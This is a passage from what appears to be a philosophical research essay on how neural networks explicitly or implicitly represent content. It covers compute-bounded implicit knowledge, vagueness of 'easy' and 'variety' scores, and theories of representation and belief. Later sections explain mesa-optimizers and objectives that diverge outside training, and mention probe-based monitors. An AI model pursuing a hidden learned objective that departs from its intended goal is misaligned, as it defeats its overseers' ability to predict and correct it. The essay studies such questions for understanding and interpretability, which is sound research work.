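In several of these cases, an outside algorithm could extract more information from a model than its answers contain. Hongler and Emil (2025) use this difference to define two kinds of knowledge in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, which proposes games scored by the probabilities a model gives to texts. They define a model's explicit knowledge as the set of questions it can usually answer correctly, and its implicit knowledge as everything an algorithm could compute from its probabilities. Both terms concern answers to questions, so they don't match the explicit and implicit representation discussed so far.

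With no limit on the algorithm, this implicit knowledge is enormous. Hongler and Emil accept that it includes perfect chess for any model that can recognize a legal move, since an algorithm could use the model to search every possible game. Similarly, if a model can check whether a three-colouring of a map-like network of points gives connected points different colours, an algorithm could find a valid colouring by trying them all. There are 59,049 colourings to try for 10 points and about $5\times10^{47}$ for 100.

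Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, add a fixed computation budget to both definitions. If $c(q)$ is the least computation that an algorithm needs to answer question $q$ using model $M$, the implicit knowledge within budget $B$ is

$$I_B(M)=\{q : c(q)\le B\}.$$

For any one budget, a question is either in the set or not, but a larger budget can only add questions, so we can rank them by the smallest budget that includes them. In the reversal example, finding the right name takes one run per name on the list, so 30 names take 30 runs and a million names take a million. The reversed fact becomes gradually less available as the list grows, with no obvious point at which the model stops "having" it. This ranking applies Kirsh's measure of effort to a whole model instead of one of its states.

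The budget also has to specify the algorithm's access to the model. Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues use the example of a sentence's probability. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 1/10. An algorithm that can read these probabilities multiplies 20 numbers and gets $10^{-20}$, but one that can only collect the model's outputs would need around $10^{20}$ of them to see the sentence once.

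Limiting an algorithm's computation doesn't limit the information built into it. A program that contains a list of capitals can output that Madrid is in Spain almost instantly, without using the model. The definition would then credit the model with knowledge that is in the program, much as a flexible alignment map can supply the solution to a task. One remedy is to run the same program on an untrained model and count only the improvement. That would exclude the contribution of the list of capitals, but it would still include the contribution of the search through chess games if the trained model supplied the rules. We would still have to decide how much of the resulting play to credit to the model.

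### Does reasoning reveal content or create it?

Written reasoning is an algorithm that a model runs on itself. Hongler and Emil say that its results could count as explicit knowledge, because the model states them, or as implicit knowledge, because a procedure extracts them. (In their survey, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use "implicit reasoning" for something else, namely steps that a model carries out without writing them.)

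In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. Most of their questions asked for a single fact, so there was little to work out. Reasoning still made a correct answer more likely to appear, even in up to 100 attempts. To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, they replaced it in Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think" repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent with the filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less. Accuracy eventually fell when the filler became very long, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

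The filler contains no facts about the question, so any answer it brings out must come from the weights. This is good evidence that some facts are stored but take more computation than usual to recall.

Real reasoning also supplies related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This helped more than filler of similar length. The model at first gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but gave the right one after it received a list of the other kings. Perhaps the list recreated the kind of text in which the model had learned the tenth name. Similarly, the single-biography model could supply an employer only after the rest of the biography.

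Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. It produced correct answers for at most about 20 per cent of the facts that weren't encoded, and some of those answers may have been inferences or lucky guesses. For simple facts, then, reasoning mostly helps a model recall what it has already encoded.

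Comparisons are different because a model that stores Anya's subject, Sabrina's subject and the ranking may never have had a state that meant "Anya's subject ranks higher". It creates such a state when it writes out the two subjects and compares them. The conclusion adds no information about the world, because it follows from facts already in the weights, just as 5 follows from ∛125. Whether we say that the model "already knew" the conclusion depends on how much computation we allow before the answer.

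Reasoning can also create falsehoods. Gekhman and colleagues checked the factual claims that Gemini wrote on its way to an answer. On one set of questions, 41.4 per cent of the answers were correct when all the claims were true, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Part of the gap might arise because hard questions lead to both false claims and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when they compared different attempts at the same question. So a sentence in a model's reasoning isn't enough to show that the model had already stored its content. A direct test would be to teach a model one set of invented facts, withhold a similar set, and compare how often its reasoning produces each.

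## Where ease and variety are vague

In the reversal example, a fact becomes gradually harder to recover as the list of names grows. At some point it stops being easy to recover, but no single extra name makes the difference.

"Easy" is vague in the philosopher's sense because it has borderline cases that no further investigation would settle. People often use "vagueness" for three other problems as well. A content that is easy for one reader can be hard for another, there is no agreed way to count tasks, and one state may score higher on ease while another scores higher on variety. These problems have different remedies, so a researcher who calls all of them "vagueness" is likely to apply the wrong one.

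### One more hidden unit

Suppose we order a million contents by the number of hidden units in the smallest reader that can recover each one. The first needs one unit, the second needs two (as the language does in the exclusive-or code), and so on up to a million. The first content is easy to recover. If one content is easy to recover, then surely the next, which needs only one more unit, is easy too. Repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that the last content is also easy to recover.

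This is a sorites paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for one. The cases must be ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last. A series of cases ordered by number of hidden units meets all three. So does a series ordered by number of tasks, because taking one task away from a content with many uses never seems to leave it with few.

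The loss-capacity curve already shows how large a reader each content needs. But it doesn't determine whether two units, or forty, is few enough to count as easy, so better measurement won't give us a cut-off.

"Linearly readable" is a useful and precise term, but it doesn't mean "easy". The natural place to draw a line is between linear readers, which match the first operation of the next block, and readers with hidden units. If only linearly readable contents counted as easy, though, the exclusive-or code would be grouped with a cipher that takes an hour to break, even though reading the code takes just two of the thousands of units in an MLP block.

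Philosophers disagree about how to treat borderline cases. Suppose forty hidden units is a borderline case of "easy", and one laboratory calls a forty-unit content easy while another denies it. On the hidden-boundary account, "easy" has an exact cut-off, fixed by how people use the word, so one laboratory is wrong, although nobody could find out which. Supervaluationists count a statement as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, and false only if it is false on every one, so neither laboratory's claim is true or false. On a degree theory, each claim is partly true.

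None of these accounts would lead either laboratory to run a different experiment. They agree about the first and last contents, and that if a fifty-unit content is easy, a forty-unit one is too. The choice between them matters more for explicitness as a whole. If truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1, then two states can be ranked by the degree to which they count as explicit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to this kind of ranking in the case of colour. Two reddish patches can differ in hue, brightness and saturation, and we may be unable to say which is redder. Similarly, one state may be easier to read and another more widely used, so a degree theorist would need to decide how to combine the two dimensions before assigning numbers.

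### Easy for whom?

Two analysts who disagree about how easy the parity code is to read may have different readers in mind. If so, both can be right, and naming the readers would resolve the disagreement.

That is relativity, and removing it doesn't remove vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on vagueness illustrates this with "tall". Whether a height counts as tall depends on the comparison group, but even once the group is specified, some people are borderline tall. In the same way, "easy for a linear reader" doesn't specify how small the reader's loss must be or how many labelled examples it may have, though ten is clearly few and ten million clearly isn't.

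If we specify everything, the question becomes precise. For example, "Can a linear reader get its loss below 0.1 bits after training on 1,000 labels by this procedure?" has a yes-or-no answer, apart from chance variation between training runs. But this question no longer contains the word "easy", and whoever chose 0.1 and 1,000 could have chosen slightly different numbers.

A third kind of unclarity comes from not having looked hard enough. In the encyclopedia's example, people can't tell by looking whether a boy is obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index, which settles some cases that looking doesn't. A case is borderline in the full sense only if no method could settle it. Many probing results are uncertain only because no one has looked hard enough. If the largest probe so far does only moderately well on a content, a larger one might do much better, so it would be a mistake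 to call that content "borderline explicit" while the experiment is unfinished.

### One task or two?

A variety score depends on whether naming a country's capital counts as a different task from naming its currency. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, the answers to four questions followed the swap to French, but the continuation of the passage and the judgment of whether it changed language did not. The table is based on the assumption that answers to further questions about the language would also follow the swap, and that no part of the continuation would.

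| Way of counting | Tasks that follow the swap | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| All six kept separate | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Author, greeting and currency merged | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| All four questions merged | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Ten more questions added | 14 of 16 | 0.88 |
| Continuation split into vocabulary, grammar, spelling and punctuation | 4 of 9 | 0.44 |

The model behaves the same way in every row. Splitting a task the state serves raises the score towards 1, and splitting one it doesn't serve lowers it towards 0. If there is at least one task of each kind, an analyst who is free to split tasks can produce any fraction between 0 and 1.

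People who build training and test sets for AI models face the same question, and some have written down rules. *Trace* (2026), a collection of visual reasoning tasks, treats two task definitions as the same only if they match in the kind of scene, the steps of the computation, the form of the answer and the scoring. Changing a colour or a category named in the question doesn't make a new task, but changing an intermediate step does. By that rule, naming the capital of France and naming the capital of Germany are clearly one task. It is harder to decide whether naming a country's capital and naming its currency are one task or two. They are one if the computation is "look up this attribute of this country", with "capital" and "currency" as possible values of the attribute. They are two if looking up a capital and looking up a currency are different steps. The rule is exact once someone has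 described the computation, but for a trained network that description is usually what we are trying to discover.

*Gym-Anything* (2026) grades similarity instead. It contains more than 10,000 tasks in over 200 software environments. To keep near-duplicates from appearing in both the training and test sets, it uses a language model to rate each pair of tasks from the same environment on an eight-point scale, with separate points for unrelated tasks, rephrased versions, duplicates, and one task containing the other. It then links highly similar pairs and keeps all tasks connected by a chain of links in the same set. This brings back the sorites, because the first and last tasks in a long chain may have little in common. Grouping too many tasks together does little harm when the aim is to prevent leaks between training and test data, but it could reduce a hundred tasks to one when the aim is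 to count uses.

Some conclusions hold whichever rule is chosen. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how models improve as they train on more distinct tasks. It fitted a curve of the form $L = KD^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$, where $L$ is the loss, $D$ the number of distinct tasks and $\alpha$ the rate of improvement. Its main rule counted two tasks as distinct if numerical summaries of their descriptions were far enough apart. Five alternative rules gave values of $\alpha$ between 0.238 and 0.261, compared with 0.41 for adding new environments and 0.11 for repeating attempts at the same tasks, so the choice of rule did not change the order of the three.

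The form of the curve helps to explain this. If a stricter or looser rule multiplies every count by $c$, then

$$K(cD)^{-\alpha} = (Kc^{-\alpha})D^{-\alpha},$$

so the constant in front changes and $\alpha$ doesn't. A variety score would also survive a rule that multiplied the served and unserved tasks by the same factor. The trouble comes from rules that split one group more finely than the other, as in the table.

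We could also give similar tasks less weight instead of deciding whether they are the same. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) develops this idea for benchmarks, where many near-identical tasks would favour models that are good at them. Someone supplies a measure of the distance between tasks, and tasks that are close together then share weight. If questions about capitals and currencies are close together and continuing a text is far from both, the two questions might get a quarter of the weight each and the continuation half. Adding twenty similar questions would then hardly change the continuation's weight.

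Even with an agreed distance, groups within groups are hard to weight. Suppose three questions lie close together and the continuation lies far away, so that the three share a weight of a half. If they are equally far apart, each gets a sixth. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, it seems natural to give the third a quarter and the other two an eighth each. As all three questions become more alike, the two arrangements become almost indistinguishable, but the third question still gets a sixth in one and a quarter in the other. Berriaud and Wattenhofer conclude that we can't require every group's total weight to stay fixed when near-copies join it. They require only that a near-copy leave the weights of distant tasks almost unchanged, and they construct weights that meet this and their other conditions in ordinary Euclidean space. They leave the choice of distance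 to the user.

We can compare two states without counting tasks when one serves every task the other does. Suppose the first state serves capitals and currencies, the second serves only capitals, and the third serves only continuing the text. Merging or splitting tasks can change whether the first state scores above the third, but it can never put the second above the first, because the first serves everything the second does, whatever weight each task gets. So "this state serves all the tasks that one serves, and more" is a stronger claim than "this state has a variety of 0.67".

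### Three states and two scores

Suppose we have chosen the readers and counted the tasks. Three invented states might then score as follows, with two overall scores that weight ease and variety differently.

| State | Ease | Variety | Equal weights | 0.6 for ease, 0.4 for variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

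C comes last on any weighting because it scores below both A and B on each dimension. B beats A with equal weights, but A beats B once the weight on ease passes 6/11, or about 0.55.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, study this problem for words such as "healthy" and "athletic", which depend on several things at once. They treat each dimension like a voter ranking the things being compared, and ask how many acceptable rules there are for combining these rankings into an overall one. If there are none, the word has no coherent overall sense. If there is one, comparisons are sharp, and if there are several, comparisons are vague. A comparison is determinately true if it is true on every acceptable rule.

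On this account, A and B are both determinately more explicit than C. If weights on ease from 0.5 to 0.6 are all acceptable, it is indeterminate whether A is more explicit than B. The ranking can become determinate without an exact weight. If the purpose makes ease at least slightly more important, so that every acceptable weight on it is above 0.55, then A is determinately more explicit than B.

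Comparisons can also have their own sorites. Suppose a fourth state has a variety of 0.5, and its ease rises from 0.40 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01. At 0.40 it is no easier to read than B and has fewer uses, so B is more explicit. As its ease rises, it draws level with B at 0.60 if ease has a weight of 0.6, and at 0.70 if the weights are equal. By 0.90 it scores higher than B whatever weight ease has between 0.5 and 0.6. When its ease is between 0.60 and 0.70, it is indeterminate which state is more explicit, even if we know both states' scores for ease and variety exactly.

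Choosing weights also assumes that a tenth of a point of ease is comparable to a tenth of a point of variety. The earlier results on ease scores suggest that their order is more reliable than their values. Squaring the ease scores keeps their order, but A's becomes 0.81 and B's 0.16. With equal weights, A now has 0.505 and B has 0.48, so the winner has changed although neither state has become easier to read relative to the other. The form of the rule matters too. If we multiply the scores, using 0.6 and 0.4 as exponents, then

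$$0.9^{0.6}\times 0.2^{0.4} \approx 0.49, \qquad 0.4^{0.6}\times 0.8^{0.4} \approx 0.53,$$

and B wins with the same weights that gave A the victory when we added.

If we use only the order of states on each dimension, we run into a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which D'Ambrosio and Hedden restate for adjectives. We might want a rule that works for any pattern of scores, ranks all the states consistently, and puts one state above another if it is higher on every dimension. We might also want the ranking of two states to depend only on their own scores, and neither dimension to decide every comparison where the states differ on it. With three or more states, no rule can meet all these conditions using orders alone. The same theorem applies to benchmarks, with tasks in place of dimensions. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes work by Zhang and Hardt that uses it to show a trade-off between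 the diversity of a benchmark's tasks and its stability, so using varied tasks to measure variety may make a benchmark less stable.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden think most such words are coherent but vague, because their dimensions give more information than a ranking. That helps here only if both scores also give more than a ranking. Variety, measured as a share of tasks, has a meaningful zero, and 0.8 is twice 0.4 once the tasks are fixed, but ease may give only a ranking. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixed cases. It shows that, under conditions similar to Arrow's, if two dimensions have different kinds of scale and no common unit, the overall ranking must ignore one of them completely.

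We can see why by trying to rank A above B. If only the order of ease matters, an ease of 0.9 against 0.4 counts for no more than 0.4001 against 0.4. So a state with an ease of 0.4001 and a variety of 0.2 must also rank above B, and the same holds for any smaller lead in ease. If tiny changes in a score can never flip a ranking, then a state that exactly ties with B on ease and has a quarter of its variety must rank at least as high as B, which means variety no longer matters. Ranking B above A leads to similar trouble for ease.

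Hedden and Nebel think the best response to the theorem is to reject its assumption about how measurement limits the rules we may use. This keeps overall rankings possible, but they don't claim to have found the right one. Nobody has proposed a reason to prefer one way of weighing hidden units against tasks, so an overall explicitness score would mostly reflect its designer's choices.

### Thresholds, partial rankings and separate scores

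Researchers often want a yes-or-no answer, and they can get one by setting a threshold for a stated purpose. A team that needs a monitor that takes little compute might call a content explicit if a linear probe trained on 1,000 labels detects it with 99 per cent accuracy. According to the article on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we should judge such stipulations by whether they are simple, fruitful and reasonably close to ordinary usage. The team doesn't have to show that 98.9 per cent accuracy differs in kind from 99, but it must specify the purpose when it calls a content explicit, because a content that meets the monitor's threshold may be useless to the model's later blocks. Adding a "borderline" category would still be arbitrary, since it needs two cut-offs instead of one.

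With two dimensions, the team would also have to decide how many thresholds a state must pass. D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss a proposal by the linguist Galit Sassoon that "healthy" requires passing on every dimension and "sick" on just one. If the threshold is 0.5 on both dimensions, A and B each pass on only one, so they count as explicit if "explicit" works like "sick" but not if it works like "healthy". Counting passes is also a poor way to compare states, because it treats a state with scores of 0.95 and 0.9 as equal to one with 0.6 and 0.6, although the first is better on both dimensions.

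A more cautious policy ranks one state above another only if it is at least as good on both dimensions and better on one. That puts A and B above C and leaves A and B unranked. It needs no weights or common unit, and if we compare variety by which tasks each state serves, it doesn't depend on how we count tasks either. But it leaves many pairs unranked. If ease and variety were unrelated, they would give opposite orders for about half of all pairs, and the policy would rank none of those. Requiring the order to hold for several kinds of reader would leave even more unranked. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think it implausible that most words leave so many pairs unranked, and suspect that one state usually is at least as explicit as the other even when it is vague which. They may be right about ordinary language, but a researcher who can't establish the order loses nothing by leaving the states unranked.

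The third option is to report both scores separately, which Hedden and Nebel call disaggregating. They point out that this isn't always enough, because someone choosing between two policies has to decide which is better overall, even when several things matter. An overall verdict is much less necessary for explicitness. An engineer who wants to build a monitor needs to know how easily a probe can read the content. Someone who wants to predict whether changing the content will affect a new task needs to know which tasks it already affects, and averaging the two scores wouldn't tell either person more.

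The best default is therefore to report separate scores for ease and variety, along with the reader, the budget and the actual list of tasks. Researchers can add a partial ranking with no extra work, and a threshold when a decision requires one. Reporting both scores deals with disagreement between the two dimensions, and naming the reader addresses the fact that the scores depend on it. Listing the tasks lets other people merge or split them. There is still no cut-off, but this may matter less than it seems if few actual contents are near the border.

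### Is there a gap in practice?

A vague word can cause no trouble in practice. Suppose every content in a model scored either above 0.8 on both ease and variety or below 0.2 on both. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 would then sort the contents the same way, and any weighting of the two scores would rank the first group above the second. Hadley defended the ordinary distinction between explicit and implicit as coherent, and a gap like this would also make it a good description of the model.

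Benson-Tilsen's claim that one kind of availability tends to bring others is a reason to expect something of the sort. The claim is plausible for some changes. If a network moves a content from a private code into a format that many blocks already read, all of those blocks gain access to it at once. A content that came to meet a structural condition, such as the one in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, might also gain many uses in one step.

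But he presents no data, and some cases in his own essay suggest otherwise. A programmer can rewrite code so that it performs one additional task but is less well organized, which makes most of its parts harder to reuse. He also doubts that an element must eventually become available to everything else in a mind, since a mind may keep acquiring new regions that don't connect well with it.

Even a strong correlation between ease and variety doesn't guarantee a gap, which requires an empty middle range. Contents could be spread evenly along a line from hard and narrow to easy and versatile. Ease and variety would then nearly always agree, so we would seldom find a pair like A and B, but every point would still have close neighbours and the sorites would be as awkward as ever.

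The experiments on Claude give mixed evidence. The J-space looks like the upper group, while the state that places line breaks looks like Ana's PIN, ready for one use only. But the swaps worked in most trials for countries, about a third for months and animals, and none for number words, which puts some kinds of content in the middle. These results are averages over several contents and change with the strength of the swap, so they may be weak evidence about any single state. With four questions for each content, a variety score can take only five values, and an apparent gap might come from having so few questions.

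Selection bias is a further problem, because researchers usually study contents that a probe or a lens has already found, and these tend to be easy to read. Contents that are hard to read but serve many tasks could be common and still be missing from the literature.

A direct test would use several hundred contents in one model, chosen from the subjects of the training text without first checking whether a probe can find them. For each one, the researchers would find the smallest reader that reaches a fixed loss, then swap the content for another and record which of at least twenty tasks change to match. Any finite set of points leaves some space between neighbours, so they would have to keep adding contents to see whether new points fall in the middle. They should also repeat the test with a different family of readers, because a gap that appears only with linear probes might just separate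 contents that have their own direction from contents that take a few hidden units to decode.

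## What may be attributed to a machine on this evidence

Suppose researchers have measured how easily a model's later blocks can read "The passage is in Spanish" from a state, and how wide a variety of tasks depends on that state. They could still disagree about what the scores measure. Representing may come in degrees, which the scores measure. Or a state may first have to qualify as representing the content, and the scores then measure how available that content is. The choice matters most for low scores, because a state with very low scores represents that the passage is in Spanish to a small degree on the first view, but may not represent it at all on the second.

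### Four conditions for representing

Yetman proposes that a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions, but he leaves open whether every representation must meet them.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Information | The state carries information about the feature |
| Exploitability | The system can exploit that information |
| Behaviour | Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature |
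| Role | The state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour |

The information condition is very weak, because any mutual information above zero satisfies it. If half the passages are in Spanish and a state matches the language 51 per cent of the time, the state carries about 0.0003 bits of information about the language, which satisfies the condition. By the injectivity theorem, a transformer's final state also carries full information about whether the prompt has an odd number of vowels.

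The role condition excludes far more. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A traveller who uses the map does nothing that relates to ink, so the map represents the streets, not the ink. Similarly, if nothing a model does depends on the number of vowels, its states don't represent that number, however much information they carry about it.

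How easily a model must be able to use information depends on the meaning of "can" in "can exploit". Yetman lets readers interpret the word by whichever theory of ability they prefer, and he sets no limit on how much work this may take. Suppose a state encodes the language in a cipher that the remaining layers can't break, but that the model could break by writing out a thousand lines of working. Whether the model "can exploit" the information depends on whether we allow it those thousand lines.

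Variety enters Yetman's account through "robust behaviour", which is behaviour that small changes in the surrounding conditions don't disturb. Ana types her PIN correctly on any cash machine, in any weather, so her knowledge of it meets this condition even though it has only one use. But Yetman also wants a representation to help explain behaviour across a range of tasks, and such knowledge explains very little of that range.

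It therefore makes sense to use the conditions to decide whether a state has content, and ease and variety to describe how that content can be used. A street map may be quick or slow to read, and may serve only drivers or cyclists too, but it is a map in either case. There are also borderline cases of meeting the conditions, because a state can contribute more or less to a behaviour. Still, a state that nothing in the machine reads differs from one that has a small effect, even if a probe can read both equally easily.

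### Representing for a task

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, each relative to a task. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

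To test for use, Harding would change the activations so that they carry less information about the property, then see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. The difficulty is that we don't know how the later layers decode the information. She therefore uses a family $\mathcal{G}$ of probes as stand-ins for them. If $h$ is the original state and $a(h)$ the altered one, the change must satisfy

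$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big) \quad \text{for every successful probe } g \in \mathcal{G},$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty in the probe's answer. The change must also leave probes for other properties almost unaffected. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing the information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, that is evidence of use. If the model switches to "was" instead, the change has probably disturbed the tense.

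Harding accounts for ease by restricting the choice of probes. She provisionally suggests that they should be linear and no larger than necessary. This makes ease a pass-or-fail requirement rather than a matter of degree. She leaves open which family of probes is right, and Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with alignment maps.

Yetman objects to making representation relative to a task. His map explains how he gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it would also explain a trip between any other two points in the city. A claim that holds for only one task loses this generality. The objection is good if we test only one task, but we can test many. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, the model used the same state to answer four questions about the language, but not to continue the text. A list of such results covers more than one task without assuming that the claim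 holds for all of them.

They also disagree about misrepresentation. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. If so, moving its internal state towards "noun" should correct the judgement. Yetman replies that accuracy and success do not always go together, since a driver who stays on the highways can do well with a map that gets all the other streets wrong.

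His example shows that an inaccurate representation needn't cause failure, but Harding requires only that error be possible, and she says that misrepresentation doesn't always make performance worse. Even someone who rejects the criterion can use her test to help identify the content. Suppose a state responds to both Spanish and Galician. If it means "Spanish", it is wrong about Galician passages, and correcting it should improve the model's answers about them, but if it means "a Romance language of Spain", there is no error to correct.

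### Standards for belief

Belief requires more than representation. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about questions the model should be able to answer. Coherence requires it to be logically consistent and unaffected by rephrasing, so "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get the same verdict with its halves reversed. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the state as a system relies on a belief.

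Uniformity concerns the variety of subjects a truth direction covers, while use concerns the variety of tasks it affects. One direction might cover every subject but affect only the answers to true-or-false questions. Another might cover only cities but also affect travel advice, summaries and plans. The second would score higher on variety if we counted tasks, but lower if we counted subjects.

Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They also altered the supposed truth states and checked whether a model's true-or-false answers got worse, which tests one use of those states. A wider test would follow an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, in which a model has to advise someone leaving the house in the rain who can take an umbrella, a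 newspaper or an apple. If we push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it might recommend the newspaper.

They admit that use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because a model's output also depends on its goals. For example, a liar benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does, but says different things.

The uniformity requirement also partly serves the analyst. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, because a representation that we can't decode systematically won't help us interpret the model. This is reasonable if the aim is to build a useful tool. But a model could track truth in many separate formats that its own layers use without difficulty, and our failure to find one decoder for all of them would reflect a limit of our methods.

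### The early queen

Some content seems to explain what a system does even though no single state carries it. The standard example is Dennett's chess program, which brought its queen out early. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked where in the program that content could be and found several answers.

Information that a program doesn't store could be implicit in the order of its steps. Cummins describes a program that checks a circuit's capacitors only after confirming that the power supply works. When it reaches the instruction about capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, though its memory contains no record of this. A chess program might likewise consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if it finds no good move with the others. If its scoring favors aggressive moves, and few early moves are aggressive, it will turn to the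 queen too soon.

Some of the information could also be in the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, then a right" lead to a particular house without containing its location. Similarly, a chess program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents might exploit this weakness to draw its queen out.

Or the program could contain the instruction to move the queen early. Cummins argues that a program which executes an instruction doesn't thereby represent it, any more than a rubber band represents the rule that it should stretch when pulled. On an ordinary computer, another program called an interpreter reads the instruction, so the instruction is available to the interpreter but not to the chess program.

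The case for attributing the content is that it predicts how the program plays, so an opponent can count on chasing its queen around the board. Cummins agrees that the information is really in the system and is needed to explain what the system does, because what a system knows can affect its behaviour only through the rules it executes. The case against calling it a belief is that the program can't use it as a premise, or revise it even after losing a hundred games through early queen moves.

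Both points are right, and they support different claims. We can say that the program is disposed to move its queen early, and describe the cause, but we shouldn't say that some state means "the queen should come out early", since there is no such state to swap. If the early queen moves depend on good opponents, they would stop against weaker ones. If they depend on the order in which the program considers its pieces, changing that order would stop them. A language model that always answers in the user's language could be like any of these programs, so its behaviour alone doesn't show that it represents a rule about which language to use.

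### An explicitly represented objective

A well-known definition in AI safety depends on the word "explicitly". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything, although its designer does.

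Training can produce a network that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish such a network's mesa-objective, which it uses internally, from its behavioural objective, which it appears to pursue. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, since we can define one that gives it a score of 1 for doing exactly what it does.

The distinction matters when a system leaves its training environment. In one example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behaviour in those mazes, but if the doors are blue and other objects are red, the two goals lead the agent to different places.

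Consider three invented agents that all reach the red doors.

| Agent | How it chooses a route | What we must change to send it to blue doors |
|---|---|---|
| Stored goal | Its search reads a state that means "red door" and compares routes with it | That state |
| Built-in scoring | Its search uses fixed weights to give a higher score to routes that end at red doors | The weights that score routes |
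| Habits | It follows many separate rules, such as "if red is on the left, turn left" | Every rule |

The agent with a stored goal clearly meets the definition, and the one with habits clearly doesn't. The agent with built-in scoring is harder to classify. By Cummins's distinction, it executes its objective without representing it, but many ordinary planning programs also have their scoring built in, and Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimizers.

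A graded notion handles this agent better. Its objective is fairly explicit for the search, because the search can easily apply it to any new route. The variety of its uses depends on how many kinds of decision the same scoring governs. The drawback is that being an optimizer also becomes a matter of degree. We could gradually turn the agent with habits into the one with built-in scoring by merging its rules a few at a time, and no single merger would make it an optimizer.

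Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in unfamiliar conditions because it computes its behaviour from that objective. This is plausible if the objective governs many kinds of decision. If it only scores routes through mazes, we have little reason to expect consistent aims elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search is enough to produce coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. We could test this assumption in a particular system by altering the objective and measuring which decisions change.

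Another difficulty is that a state with the content "the box is on the target" could be either a prediction or an aim. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post that relates alignment to older philosophical work on content, distinguishes states that represent how the world is from desire-like states that represent how the system would like it to be. Yetman restricts his four conditions to the first kind. A probe can't separate the two, but an intervention might, since an agent with an altered aim should work towards the new outcome, while one with an altered prediction should only expect it.

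### Networks that plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found good evidence of internal planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The network had no built-in model of the game to plan with. They say that a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

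Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it, whether a box would later leave it, and in which direction. The simplest probes used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, with five possible answers, so they had 160 weights. They did far better than probes that received the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, these usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The agent abandoned routes that turned out to be impossible. By altering the states that carried a plan, the researchers could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different one.

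This is strong evidence for search, which is half of the definition of an optimizer. It is weaker evidence for an explicitly represented objective, because both probes concern future moves rather than the standard the agent uses to choose among them. The agent must have some way to prefer a route that works, but this could be in its weights, as with built-in scoring.

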